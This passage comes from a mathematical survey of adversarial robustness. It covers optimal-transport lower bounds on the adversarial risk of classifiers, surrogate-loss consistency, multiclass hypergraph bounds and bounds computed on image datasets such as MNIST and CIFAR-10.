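Campi and colleagues compared the flight intervals with data from four other flights. They multiplied the rate of failed predictions by four, as if each group of four measurements came from one attack region. This gave adversarial risks of 0.076 for the ordinary model and 0.014 for the robust one, both within the predicted intervals. The check is rough because it counts groups with several failures more than once and samples only four points from regions that contain infinitely many.

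Computing $s$ also requires knowing whether any attack in the region succeeds. For the polynomial bands in the flight example, Campi and colleagues could find the worst attack exactly. When this is impossible, they suggest checking a grid of points, which may miss successful attacks and make $s$ too small.

The theorem covers models trained by convex optimisation with penalties for violated constraints. Support vector machines for classification are trained this way, but their discrete labels make one of the theorem's assumptions harder to satisfy. The theorem does not cover neural networks because their training is not convex. Campi and colleagues expect recent results for non-convex problems to extend the method to classifiers that minimise training error. Even then, the bound would be useful only if the examples that determine the trained network and those that an attacker can break together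 made up a small share of the training set.

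## Optimal transport and the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach

The bounds so far are upper bounds on the adversarial risk of a trained classifier. Optimal transport shows how low any classifier's adversarial risk can be on a given distribution. For two equally likely classes, it gives this optimal adversarial risk exactly. The theory generalises the pairing argument from the opening example of two uniform classes: if an attacker can move two inputs from different classes to the same point, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

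### A matching problem with four points

Suppose the data consist of four equally likely points on a line, with class 0 at 0 and 2 and class 1 at 1 and 3.5. Without an attacker, a classifier can label all four correctly. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can bring two points together if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, by moving both to their midpoint.

For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attacker can merge the point at 1 with the point at 0 or the point at 2. Both pairs include the point at 1, so a classifier needs to err only on that point. Predicting class 0 below 2.75 and class 1 above it gives an adversarial risk of 1/4. For $\varepsilon=0.75$, the attacker can also merge the points at 2 and 3.5. The pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3.5) share no point, so every classifier errs on at least two of the four points under attack. The optimal adversarial risk is then 1/2, which a constant classifier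 attains.

To state this as a transport problem, let the cost $c(x,x')$ of pairing a class-0 point $x$ with a class-1 point $x'$ be 0 if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart and 1 otherwise.

| Class 0 | Class 1 | Distance | Cost for $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Cost for $\varepsilon=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

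A coupling $\pi$ of the class distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$ pairs all the probability in one class with all the probability in the other. The transport cost is the lowest average cost of any coupling:

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\inf_\pi\;\mathbb E_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,c(x,x').$$

For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the lowest average cost of any coupling is 1/2, so $D_\varepsilon=1/2$. For $\varepsilon=0.75$, pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.5 has cost 0, so $D_\varepsilon=0$. In both cases, the optimal adversarial risk is $\frac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$.

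Kantorovich duality gives a way to prove that no cheaper coupling exists. Assign a number $u(x)$ to every class-0 point and $v(x')$ to every class-1 point, such that $v(x')-u(x)\le c(x,x')$ for all pairs. Averaging this inequality over any coupling shows that the mean of $v$ minus the mean of $u$ is at most the coupling's cost. The duality theorem states that the best choice of these numbers, known as potentials, closes the gap:

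$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\sup_{u,v}\;\big(\mathbb E_{p_1}v-\mathbb E_{p_0}u\big).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.5$, let $v$ be 1 at 3.5 and set all other values to 0. The constraint holds because pairing 3.5 with either class-0 point costs 1. The difference in means is 1/2, so no coupling can cost less than 1/2.

### The theorem for two equally likely classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog, in their 2019 paper, prove that the formula holds for general distributions:

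$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big).$$

To see that no classifier can do better, take any classifier $f$. Let $u(x)$ be 1 if some attack makes $f$ misclassify the class-0 point $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $v(x')$ be 1 if $f$ classifies the class-1 point $x'$ correctly under every attack, and 0 otherwise. Then $v(x')-u(x)$ is positive only if $f$ classifies both points correctly under every attack. This is impossible if the points are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the potentials $u$ and $v$ satisfy the constraint. The mean of $v$ minus the mean of $u$ is $1-2R_\varepsilon(f)$, so $1-2R_\varepsilon(f)\le D_\varepsilon$, and hence $R_\varepsilon(f)\ge\frac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$.

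The other direction requires a classifier that reaches this value. Because the costs are all 0 or 1, the potentials need only take these values as well. This special case of duality is Strassen's theorem:

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\sup_{A\text{ closed}}\big(p_1(A)-p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big),$$

where $A^r$ is the set of points within distance $r$ of $A$. For any such $A$, consider the classifier that predicts class 1 on $A^\varepsilon$ and class 0 elsewhere. It withstands every attack on class-1 points in $A$, because their balls lie inside $A^\varepsilon$. An attacker can make it err on a class-0 point only if that point lies in $A^{2\varepsilon}$. Its adversarial risk is therefore at most $\frac12\big(1-p_1(A)+p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big)$, which comes as close as desired to $\frac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$ for a suitable $A$.

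Pydi and Jog's proof uses Strassen's theorem in this way. Bhagoji and colleagues build the classifier from an optimal coupling. They keep every class-1 point that the coupling pairs at cost 1. The classifier must then give up all class-0 points within $2\varepsilon$ of a kept point, which lets it keep their zero-cost class-1 partners, and the process repeats. This chain never reaches a class-0 point that the coupling pairs at cost 1, because otherwise re-pairing the points along the chain would lower the total cost. For finite data, the result is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem: the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no points equals the smallest number of points whose removal ends every conflict.

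An attacker can also use an optimal coupling to attack, by moving both members of each zero-cost pair to their midpoint. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier to plan this, and the attack forces an error rate of at least $R^*_\varepsilon$ on any classifier. Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that the game between classifier and attacker has an equilibrium in Euclidean space, so neither side gains by moving second.

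The bound also holds for Gibbs classifiers and majority votes. At the point where two inputs from different classes meet, a randomised classifier's probabilities of error on the two classes add up to 1, so randomising cannot reduce the combined error there.

Without an attacker, $D_0$ is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the Bayes error, the lowest ordinary error rate. If $D_\varepsilon=0$, some coupling pairs almost every point with one at most $2\varepsilon$ away, and no classifier has lower adversarial risk than a constant one. For the two uniform classes, $D_\varepsilon=0.9$, which again gives $R^*_\varepsilon=0.05$.

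### Gaussian classes in one dimension

Let class 0 have mean $-1$, class 1 have mean 1, and both have variance 1. Without an attacker, a threshold at 0 is optimal and has an error rate of $\Phi(-1)\approx0.159$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An attacker with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can make the same classifier err on class-1 inputs below 0.5 and class-0 inputs above $-0.5$, so its adversarial risk is $\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.309$.

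A coupling proves that this is the optimum. Shifting class 0 to the right by $2\varepsilon=1$ moves its mean to 0. The shifted density then overlaps the class-1 density in an area of $2\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.617$. The coupling pairs the class-0 points in this overlap with the class-1 points exactly 1 to the right of their original positions, at zero cost, and pairs the rest arbitrarily. The total cost is at most 0.383, so $R^*_\varepsilon\ge\frac12(1-0.383)\approx0.309$. In general, the optimum is $\Phi(-(1-\varepsilon))$ for $\varepsilon<1$ and 1/2 for $\varepsilon\ge1$.

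Many transport problems on the line have a simpler solution, which pairs points in order from left to right. Here it would pair each $x$ with $x+2$, at a cost of 1 per pair. Under the 0-1 cost, an optimal coupling instead brings as many pairs as possible within reach, however far apart the remaining pairs are.

In this example the best threshold is 0 for every budget below 1, but Pydi and Jog show that the optimal boundary moves when the variances differ. Suppose both classes have mean 0, with standard deviations 2 and 1. The best classifier predicts the wider class outside an interval $[-b,b]$. Without an attacker, $b\approx1.36$ and the error rate is 0.339. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the best $b$ is about 2.35, where the wider class's density at $b+\varepsilon$ equals the narrower class's density at $b-\varepsilon$, and the adversarial risk is 0.455. Keeping the old boundary would give a risk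 of 0.519, which is worse than a constant classifier.

### The best linear classifier in higher dimensions

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, for attacks in any norm:

$$R^*_\varepsilon=\Phi(-\alpha),\qquad \alpha=\min_{\lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)} .$$

The attacker shifts class 1 by $-z$ and class 0 by $z$, which moves the two means towards each other. The quantity $\alpha$ is the remaining distance from each mean to the origin, in units of the noise. Shifting the classes this way and pairing points where they overlap gives a lower bound on the risk of any classifier. The linear classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$ attains this bound, so no nonlinear classifier can do better.

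If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the attack is $\ell_2$, the best $z$ points along $\mu$, and the same linear classifier is optimal for every budget below $\lVert\mu\rVert_2$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker instead shrinks each coordinate of $\mu$ toward zero by up to $\varepsilon$. This makes coordinates with absolute value at most $\varepsilon$ useless, so the optimal classifier ignores them.

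Suppose $\mu$ has one coordinate equal to 1 and 300 equal to 0.1. Measured by squared length, the weak coordinates together carry three times as much signal as the strong one, but an adversary with a budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$ can erase all of them.

| Linear classifier | Error without an attacker | Adversarial risk at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to $\mu$ | 0.023 | 0.326 |
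| First coordinate only | 0.159 | 0.184 |

Each row is optimal for one column, so no classifier can minimise both error rates. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the mismatch between the attacker's norm and the geometry of the data. They note that Ilyas and colleagues independently observed something similar about features that help ordinary classification but are not reliable under attack.

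### Learning the means from data

So far the classifier has known $\mu$. Bhagoji and colleagues also find the lowest expected risk when a learner must estimate $\mu$ from $m$ examples. They assume that the noise has identity covariance and that each coordinate of $\mu$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. The learner's best estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{k+m}\sum_{i=1}^m y_ix_i ,$$

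and the best strategy is to use the optimal linear classifier for this estimate. Writing $\alpha(\hat\mu)$ for the remaining distance when $\hat\mu$ replaces $\mu$, the lowest expected adversarial risk is

$$\mathbb E\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\alpha(\hat\mu)}{\sqrt{1+1/(k+m)}}\right).$$

The square root accounts for the uncertainty about $\mu$ that remains after $m$ examples. The published formula omits it, which matters little when $k+m$ is large. The table gives approximate values for $d=3{,}072$, $k=\sqrt d\approx55$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. A typical coordinate of $\mu$ then has an absolute value of about 0.1.

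| Examples | Lowest expected error without an attacker | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| 50 | below 0.000001 | 0.035 |
| 100 | below 0.000001 | 0.006 |
| $\mu$ known | below 0.000001 | below 0.0001 |

With few examples, the estimate shrinks strongly towards zero, and the attacker can erase nearly all of its coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues, who introduced this kind of model, had bounded the required sample size between orders $\varepsilon^2d/\ln d$ and $\varepsilon^2d$. An exact formula for any number of examples and any level of noise closes the gap between these bounds. It also shows that the high risk at ten examples comes from a lack of data, since a learner who knew $\mu$ could almost always withstand the attack.

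### Conditions on the theorem

The transport formula gives the lowest adversarial risk over all measurable classifiers. If a learner must choose from a smaller class, such as networks of a fixed size, $\frac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$ is still a lower bound, but the best classifier in that class may have a much higher risk.

Adversarial risk can also be well defined outside Euclidean space. Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that the points within $\varepsilon$ of a Borel set always form an analytic set, which has a probability once the underlying measure space is completed. They also show that, with this completion, the risk is the same whether the attacker chooses the worst point for each input, applies a fixed measurable map to each class, or replaces each class distribution with any other obtained by moving no point further than $\varepsilon$.

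An optimal classifier exists under mild conditions. Bhagoji and colleagues assume only that the set of permitted perturbations is closed and non-empty at every input and does not suddenly grow when the input moves slightly. Their transport cost depends only on whether two of these sets overlap, so the theorem also covers attacks that cannot be described by a distance, such as erasing a few pixels. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) gives a minimax theorem in which both an optimal classifier and a pair of optimal attacked distributions exist. The optimal classifier need not be unique. When $D_\varepsilon=0$, for example, always predicting class 0 and always predicting class 1 are both optimal.

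The factor of one half in the formula comes from the equal class probabilities. Pydi and Jog extend Strassen's theorem to two classes of unequal size. The optimal adversarial risk is then the largest amount of probability that a partial coupling can pair between the classes, using only pairs of inputs that an attacker can move to the same point. If one class makes up 10% of inputs, this risk is at most 0.1. Three or more classes need a different theory, because an attacker may move inputs from several classes to the same point.

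In practice, the distribution is also unknown, and applying the formula to a sample gives the optimal risk for that sample only. On average, this value is no higher than the true optimum, because the best classifier for the true distribution has an expected sample risk of $R^*_\varepsilon$, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. The underestimate can be severe in high dimensions, where sampled points may be far apart even if the classes overlap. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that the number of samples needed to estimate the transport cost accurately can grow exponentially with the dimension.

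Estimation is even more difficult under a hard budget, because tiny changes in the data can change the optimum abruptly. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with three equally likely points that an attacker can barely bring together, where the optimal risk is 2/3. Moving one point away, however slightly, lowers the optimal risk to 1/3.

Kim and Kwon therefore replace the hard budget with a cost that rises smoothly with the distance moved, such as $(\lVert x'-x\rVert/\varepsilon)^p$ for $p>1$. The attacker's payoff is the classification error minus this cost. Under this model, the classifier optimal for $m$ samples has an expected excess risk of order at most $m^{-1/d}$ when $d\ge3$. At CIFAR-10's dimension, this bound barely falls as $m$ grows, as with the bound for the class of all Lipschitz functions. If the data occupy a bounded region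 and have a lower intrinsic dimension, a number slightly above that dimension can replace $d$.

### Bounds from tails and moments

Dohmatob derives lower bounds that need only limited information about the classes. Suppose that in each class, the probability of an input lying further than $t$ from the class's centre is at most $\tau(t)$, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two centres. Take any coupling. By the triangle inequality, two paired points can be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart only if at least one of them lies further than $\varepsilon-\Delta/2$ from its own centre. This happens with probability at most $2\tau(\varepsilon-\Delta/2)$, and therefore

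$$R^*_\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tfrac12-\tau\!\big(\varepsilon-\tfrac\Delta2\big)\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon\ge\tfrac\Delta2 .$$

Dohmatob states a weaker version with $\tau\big((\varepsilon-\Delta)/2\big)$, because he pairs only points at most $\varepsilon$ apart. The attacker can move both points by $\varepsilon$, so points up to $2\varepsilon$ apart could be paired.

A bound on the variance is enough for a similar result. If the mean squared distance from the centre is at most $V$ in both classes, the same argument with Markov's inequality gives

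$$R^*_\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{V}{(\varepsilon-\Delta/2)^2}\right).$$

The table compares these bounds with the exact optimum for the one-dimensional Gaussians with means $-1$ and 1, where $\Delta=2$ and $V=1$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Exact optimum | Tail bound, pairs up to $2\varepsilon$ apart | Tail bound, pairs up to $\varepsilon$ apart | Variance bound, pairs up to $2\varepsilon$ apart |
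|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.183 | Vacuous | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.454 | Vacuous | 0.375 |

The bounds become informative only at budgets where no classifier can do better than a constant one. Pydi and Jog, and also Dohmatob, derive a simpler transport bound from the average distance between paired points under the best coupling (the 1-Wasserstein distance, $W_1$): $R^*_\varepsilon\ge\frac12(1-W_1/2\varepsilon)$. Here $W_1=2$, so this bound is also vacuous up to $\varepsilon=1$, where the exact optimum is already 1/2.

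High dimension makes the variance bound still weaker under $\ell_2$ attacks. If each of $d$ coordinates has variance $\sigma^2$, then $V=d\sigma^2$, and the budget must exceed $\Delta/2+\sigma\sqrt d$ before the lower bound on risk rises above zero. An attacker that strong can move a typical input to its class's centre and beyond. The advantage of these bounds is that they hold whatever the shapes of the two distributions, even when some classifier makes no errors without an attacker.

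### Approaching the optimum with a surrogate loss

Gradient-based training cannot minimise the 0-1 loss directly, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training instead minimises a surrogate, a loss $\varphi$ that decreases as the margin grows. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$ and a score function $f$, the adversarial surrogate risk is

$$S_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb E\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\varphi\big(yf(x')\big).$$

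Let $S^*_\varepsilon$ be the lowest possible value of the surrogate risk $S_\varepsilon(f)$. A surrogate loss is consistent if the adversarial risk approaches $R^*_\varepsilon$ whenever $S_\varepsilon(f)$ approaches $S^*_\varepsilon$. The usual convex losses, such as the hinge loss $\max(1-t,0)$, are consistent when there is no attacker, but no convex loss is consistent for every distribution when there is one.

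In a counterexample by Meunier and colleagues, both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the origin. The score is $1/n$ everywhere except at the origin, where it is $-1/n$. As $n$ grows, the hinge risk approaches its minimum of 1. But the attacker can move every class-1 input to the origin and every class-0 input away from it, so the adversarial risk is 1 for every $n$. A constant classifier would have a risk of 1/2. This happens because the two classes are equally likely at every point, so a convex loss has a minimum at a score of zero, and tiny scores of either sign come close to this minimum.

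A surrogate loss $\varphi$ is consistent under attack for all distributions exactly when some score $t$ makes $\frac12(\varphi(t)+\varphi(-t))$ smaller than $\varphi(0)$. The ramp loss from the Rademacher bounds, which falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin $\gamma$, meets this condition. When both labels are equally likely, a score of $\gamma$ has an average loss of 1/2, compared with 1 for a score of 0.

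Convex losses are still consistent for many distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a density, they are consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. Both properties hold exactly when some optimal attack leaves the classes equally likely only on a set of probability zero. The one-dimensional Gaussians meet this condition for every $\varepsilon<1$, since the attacked densities are equal only at 0. The condition fails at larger budgets.

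Consistency alone says nothing about speed. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves the first bounds on the rate for the surrogate risks most common in adversarial training. Suppose that under an optimal attack on the surrogate risk, the probability of class 1 given the attacked input almost never lies within $a$ of 1/2. Let $C(\eta)$ be the lowest average surrogate loss at a point where class 1 has probability $\eta$. If $C(\frac12-a)<\varphi(0)$, then every $f$ satisfies

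$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{S_\varepsilon(f)-S^*_\varepsilon}{\varphi(0)-C(\frac12-a)} .$$

The proof considers inputs on which $f$ is right at the optimally attacked point but wrong somewhere else in the ball. If the score at the attacked point is large, the surrogate loss must differ substantially between the two points. If the score is small, it already raises the surrogate risk, because the classes are not close to equally likely there. Either way, the error adds at least a certain amount to the surrogate risk.

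For the hinge loss, the multiplier on the excess surrogate risk is about $1.31/a$. When $a=1/4$, the multiplier is 5.2, so a classifier whose hinge risk is within 0.01 of the minimum has an adversarial risk within 0.052 of the optimum. If the optimal adversarial risk is zero, Frank obtains a multiplier of 1. For the ramp loss, $a$ can be 0 and the theorem gives a multiplier of 5.2 for every distribution, although an earlier result gave a multiplier of 1.

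When the attacked classes come arbitrarily close to a tie, $a$ is 0 and this bound fails for convex losses. Frank's more general theorem then gives a far looser bound, which depends on how much probability lies near the tie. For Gaussians with means $-0.5$ and 0.5, variance 1 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the optimal adversarial risk is 0.401. If the hinge risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the theorem bounds the excess adversarial risk by about 2.8, which is vacuous. The theorem can show that a classifier beats a constant one only if the excess hinge risk is below about 0.000004. Frank attributes at least one of the constants to the proof and leaves open how far the bounds can be improved.

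## Transport lower bounds computed on image data

Since nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, researchers apply the transport formula to a finite set of images. How well the result applies to new images depends on how densely the set covers the true distribution.

### Two classes

Take $k$ training images from each class. The procedure of Bhagoji and colleagues has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, which gives a $k\times k$ matrix.
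2. Replace each entry with 0 if it is at most $2\varepsilon$, and with 1 otherwise.
3. Use a standard assignment solver to find the one-to-one matching of the two classes with the lowest total cost.
4. Divide this cost by $k$ to get $D_\varepsilon$. The optimal adversarial risk on these images is $\frac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$.

Suppose $k=2{,}000$ and the best matching contains 300 pairs with cost 0. Then $D_\varepsilon=0.85$ and the optimum is 0.075, which is 300 errors among 4,000 images, one for each zero-cost pair.

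Bhagoji and colleagues used classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images from each class and an $\ell_2$ attacker. They compared the optimal error with that of an adversarially trained network under PGD on the same images.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Budget beyond which training did not converge |
|---|---|---|---|
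| MNIST | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer residual | 97% | 1.5 |

The gap between the network's error and the optimal error grew with the budget and was largest on CIFAR-10. Training failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, even though its classes are the furthest apart and an attacker needs the largest budget to raise the optimal error to 1/2. PGD may have missed some errors, in which case the true gaps are larger.

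Pydi and Jog did the same for classes 3 and 5 of these datasets and of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using 5,000 images per class. On CIFAR-10, the optimum is 0 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 and for $\ell_\infty$ budgets up to $40/255$, five times the common choice of $8/255$.

### When three classes meet

With more than two classes, a list of conflicting pairs does not determine the optimum. For example, suppose three equally likely classes have one image each, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. Every pair conflicts once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, because the attacker can then move any two images to the same point. The attacker can move all three to the same point, the centre of the triangle, only once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.577.

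When the attacker can move all three images to the same point, the classifier's probabilities for the three classes add up to at most 1 there. Its average accuracy is therefore at most 1/3, and the optimal adversarial risk is 2/3. When the attacker can move any two of them but not all three to the same point, the classifier can choose at random between the two possible classes at each such point. It then labels every image correctly half the time, whatever the attacker does, so the optimal risk is 1/2.

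A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the three images in either case, so its risk is at least 2/3. Randomising the classifier never reduces the lowest achievable risk for two classes, but it does here if the attacker must act before the random choice is made.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, represent such conflicts as a hypergraph. Its vertices are the training examples. A hyperedge is any set of examples from different classes whose perturbation balls share a point. Let $p_v$ be the weight of example $v$ and $q_v$ the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. The optimum is the solution of a linear program:

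$$R^*_\varepsilon=1-\max_q\sum_v p_vq_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge0,\quad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

The constraints are necessary because the attacker can move all the examples in a hyperedge to the same point. They are also sufficient because at each point the classifier can give every class the largest $q_v$ among the examples of that class that the attacker can move there, and the constraints ensure that these probabilities add up to at most 1.

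A set of examples from different classes forms a hyperedge for an $\ell_2$ attacker if a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can contain them all. If $S$ is the matrix of their squared distances, the smallest sphere passing through all of them has radius $1/\sqrt{2\,\mathbf 1^\top S^{-1}\mathbf 1}$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This is also the smallest sphere enclosing them when its centre lies in their convex hull. For an equilateral triangle with side 1, the formula gives a radius of 0.577.

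The dual program describes the attacker's strategy. It gives each hyperedge a weight so that the hyperedges containing $v$ have a total weight of at least $p_v$, and minimises the sum of all weights. In the triangle, the attacker can put weight 1/3 on the triple or, if there is no triple, 1/6 on each pair. These weights sum to 1/3 and 1/2, the best accuracies in the two cases. Dai and colleagues also give formulas for unequal weights, but label these accuracies as losses.

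García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, solve the same problem for general distributions. Let $\mu_i$ be the part of the distribution that belongs to class $i$. The attacker moves it to $\tilde\mu_i$, shifting no point by more than $\varepsilon$. Wherever several classes now overlap, the best a classifier can do is choose the class with the most mass. Its accuracy is therefore the total mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that is at least as large as every $\tilde\mu_i$ everywhere, and

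$$R^*_\varepsilon=1-\min\big\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\ \lambda\ge\tilde\mu_i\text{ for every class } i\big\},$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the input space and the minimum is over the attacker's moves. This is equivalent to multimarginal optimal transport, which couples all $K$ class distributions at once instead of two. For finite data it reduces to the dual program. The formulation also covers continuous distributions and attackers who pay a price that rises with distance. An optimal attack never needs to combine more than $K$ examples at a meeting point.

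### Making the computation feasible

The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 images in each of ten classes, so there are about $10^{37}$ possible hyperedges. Dai and colleagues keep only those with at most $m$ examples. Dropping the rest removes constraints, which can only raise the computed accuracy, so the truncated program still gives a valid lower bound on risk. This bound is exactly the optimal risk in an easier game, in which the classifier also receives a list of $m$ classes that includes the correct one.

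The Caro–Wei theorem from graph theory gives an upper bound on the optimum. The method puts the examples in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. No two of the kept examples conflict, so a deterministic classifier can label them all correctly under attack. An example with $c$ conflicts is kept with probability $1/(c+1)$, and some order keeps at least the average share of examples. In the triangle, every example has two conflicts, so the method keeps one of the three and gives an upper bound of 2/3. Dai and colleagues use the solution of the truncated program to make the examples it favours more likely to come early.

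On the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, the upper bound and the truncated lower bounds nearly coincide at small $\ell_2$ budgets. The upper bound starts to rise sharply at a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 has 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting sets of four, but including them did not change the lower bound. The table gives the computing times for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4.

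| Method | Side | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Below | 188 seconds |
| Up to triples | Below | 2.9 hours |
| Up to sets of four | Below | More than a day |
| Combining the optima of all 45 two-class problems | Below | 327 seconds |
| Caro–Wei | Above | 192 seconds |

Combining the optimal values from two-class problems gives a much looser lower bound, because it corresponds to an attacker who must choose a pair of classes before seeing the image.

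García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, bound the error from truncation. Let $M_k$ be the mass that $\lambda$ places at meeting points of exactly $k$ classes under an optimal attack. Ignoring meetings of more than $m$ classes lowers the computed risk by at most

$$\sum_{k>m}\Big(\frac km-1\Big)M_k .$$

For the triangle with $m=2$, this is $\frac12\times\frac13=\frac16$, exactly the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

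They tested truncation on 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attackers. Adding triples to pairs hardly changed the result while the computed risk was below 0.3. With four classes of 50 images each, they could also solve the full problem, and pairs alone almost always gave the same answer up to the same risk level. They also used Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds an entropy term to the objective and repeatedly rescales the weights until they match the data. It gives a somewhat lower value than the linear program but still runs at attack budgets where the linear program takes too long.

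### Cross-entropy

Training usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) computes the lowest possible value of this loss for two classes by minimising $-\sum_v p_v\ln q_v$ under the same constraints on $q$.

Suppose one image of class 0 conflicts with three images of class 1, all equally likely. Under the 0-1 loss, the best classifier misclassifies the single image and has a risk of 1/4. Under cross-entropy, the best classifier assigns the correct class probability 3/4 on the three images and 1/4 on the single image, for an average loss of 0.562. A classifier that always gives both classes probability 1/2 has a loss of $\ln2\approx0.693$, so the optimal loss never exceeds this value.

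A custom algorithm that repeatedly splits the conflict graph ran up to 3,000 times faster than a general solver. With 5,000 images from each of classes 3 and 7, the optimal loss exceeded zero only for $\ell_2$ budgets above about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10.

The choice of loss cannot fully explain the earlier gap in 0-1 loss, because training also fell slightly short of the optimum for cross-entropy, the loss that the networks minimise. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5, the optimal cross-entropy is 0.401, and an adversarially trained 18-layer residual network reached 0.451 on the training data. Using the optimal probabilities as training labels, with a minimum probability for the correct class, reduced the network's loss to 0.419.

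For a 50-layer network at the same budget, Bhagoji and colleagues report a training loss of 0.387, which is below the optimum. No classifier's true adversarial loss can be that low, so if both figures refer to the same images, AutoAttack must have missed some damaging perturbations. Comparing a measured loss with the optimum can therefore expose a weak attack as well as a weak defence.

### What a sample can show

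The optimal adversarial risk on a sample, $\hat R^*_\varepsilon$, is on average no higher than the true optimum, and it is 0 when the images are far apart:

$$\mathbb E\,\hat R^*_\varepsilon=\mathbb E\inf_f\hat R_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;\inf_f\mathbb E\,\hat R_\varepsilon(f)=R^*_\varepsilon,$$

$$\hat R^*_\varepsilon=0\quad\text{if all pairs of images from different classes are more than }2\varepsilon\text{ apart.}$$

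In the second line, a classifier that assigns each image the label of its nearest training image is correct throughout every perturbation ball, regardless of how well it performs on new images.

For example, if two Gaussian classes with $d=3{,}072$ have variance 1 in each coordinate and means a distance of 2 apart, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 can merge the two distributions, so the true optimum is 1/2. But in a sample of 5,000 points from each class, even the closest of the 25 million opposite-class pairs is typically about 73 apart, so the sample optimum is 0 for every budget up to about 36. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues found in experiments with simulated Gaussian data that the gap between sample and population was small in two dimensions and much larger in 100.

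The number of conflicts per image grows with the sample size, because the share of opposite-class pairs that conflict stays about the same. Suppose one pair in 10,000 conflicts. With 100 images per class, there is about one conflict, which forces one error among 200 images. With 1,000 per class, there are about 100 conflicts, which force 100 errors among 2,000 images if no two conflicts share an image. The minimum error rate rises from 0.005 to 0.05, although the distribution is the same.

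Dai and colleagues measured this effect for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7. The full training set has about 6,300 images per class.

| $\ell_2$ budget | Optimum, 1,000 images per class | Optimum, full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| 2.5 | 0.0193 | 0.0260 |
| 3.0 | 0.0877 | 0.1098 |
| 3.5 | 0.2283 | 0.2587 |

The relative difference is largest at small budgets, where conflicts are rare. This matters because García Trillos and colleagues proposed in 2024 using the computed optimum to choose the budget for adversarial training. With only 100 images per class, the calculation may make a budget look safer than it is.

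The bias does not invalidate the lower bound. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the one classifier that is best for the true distribution, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

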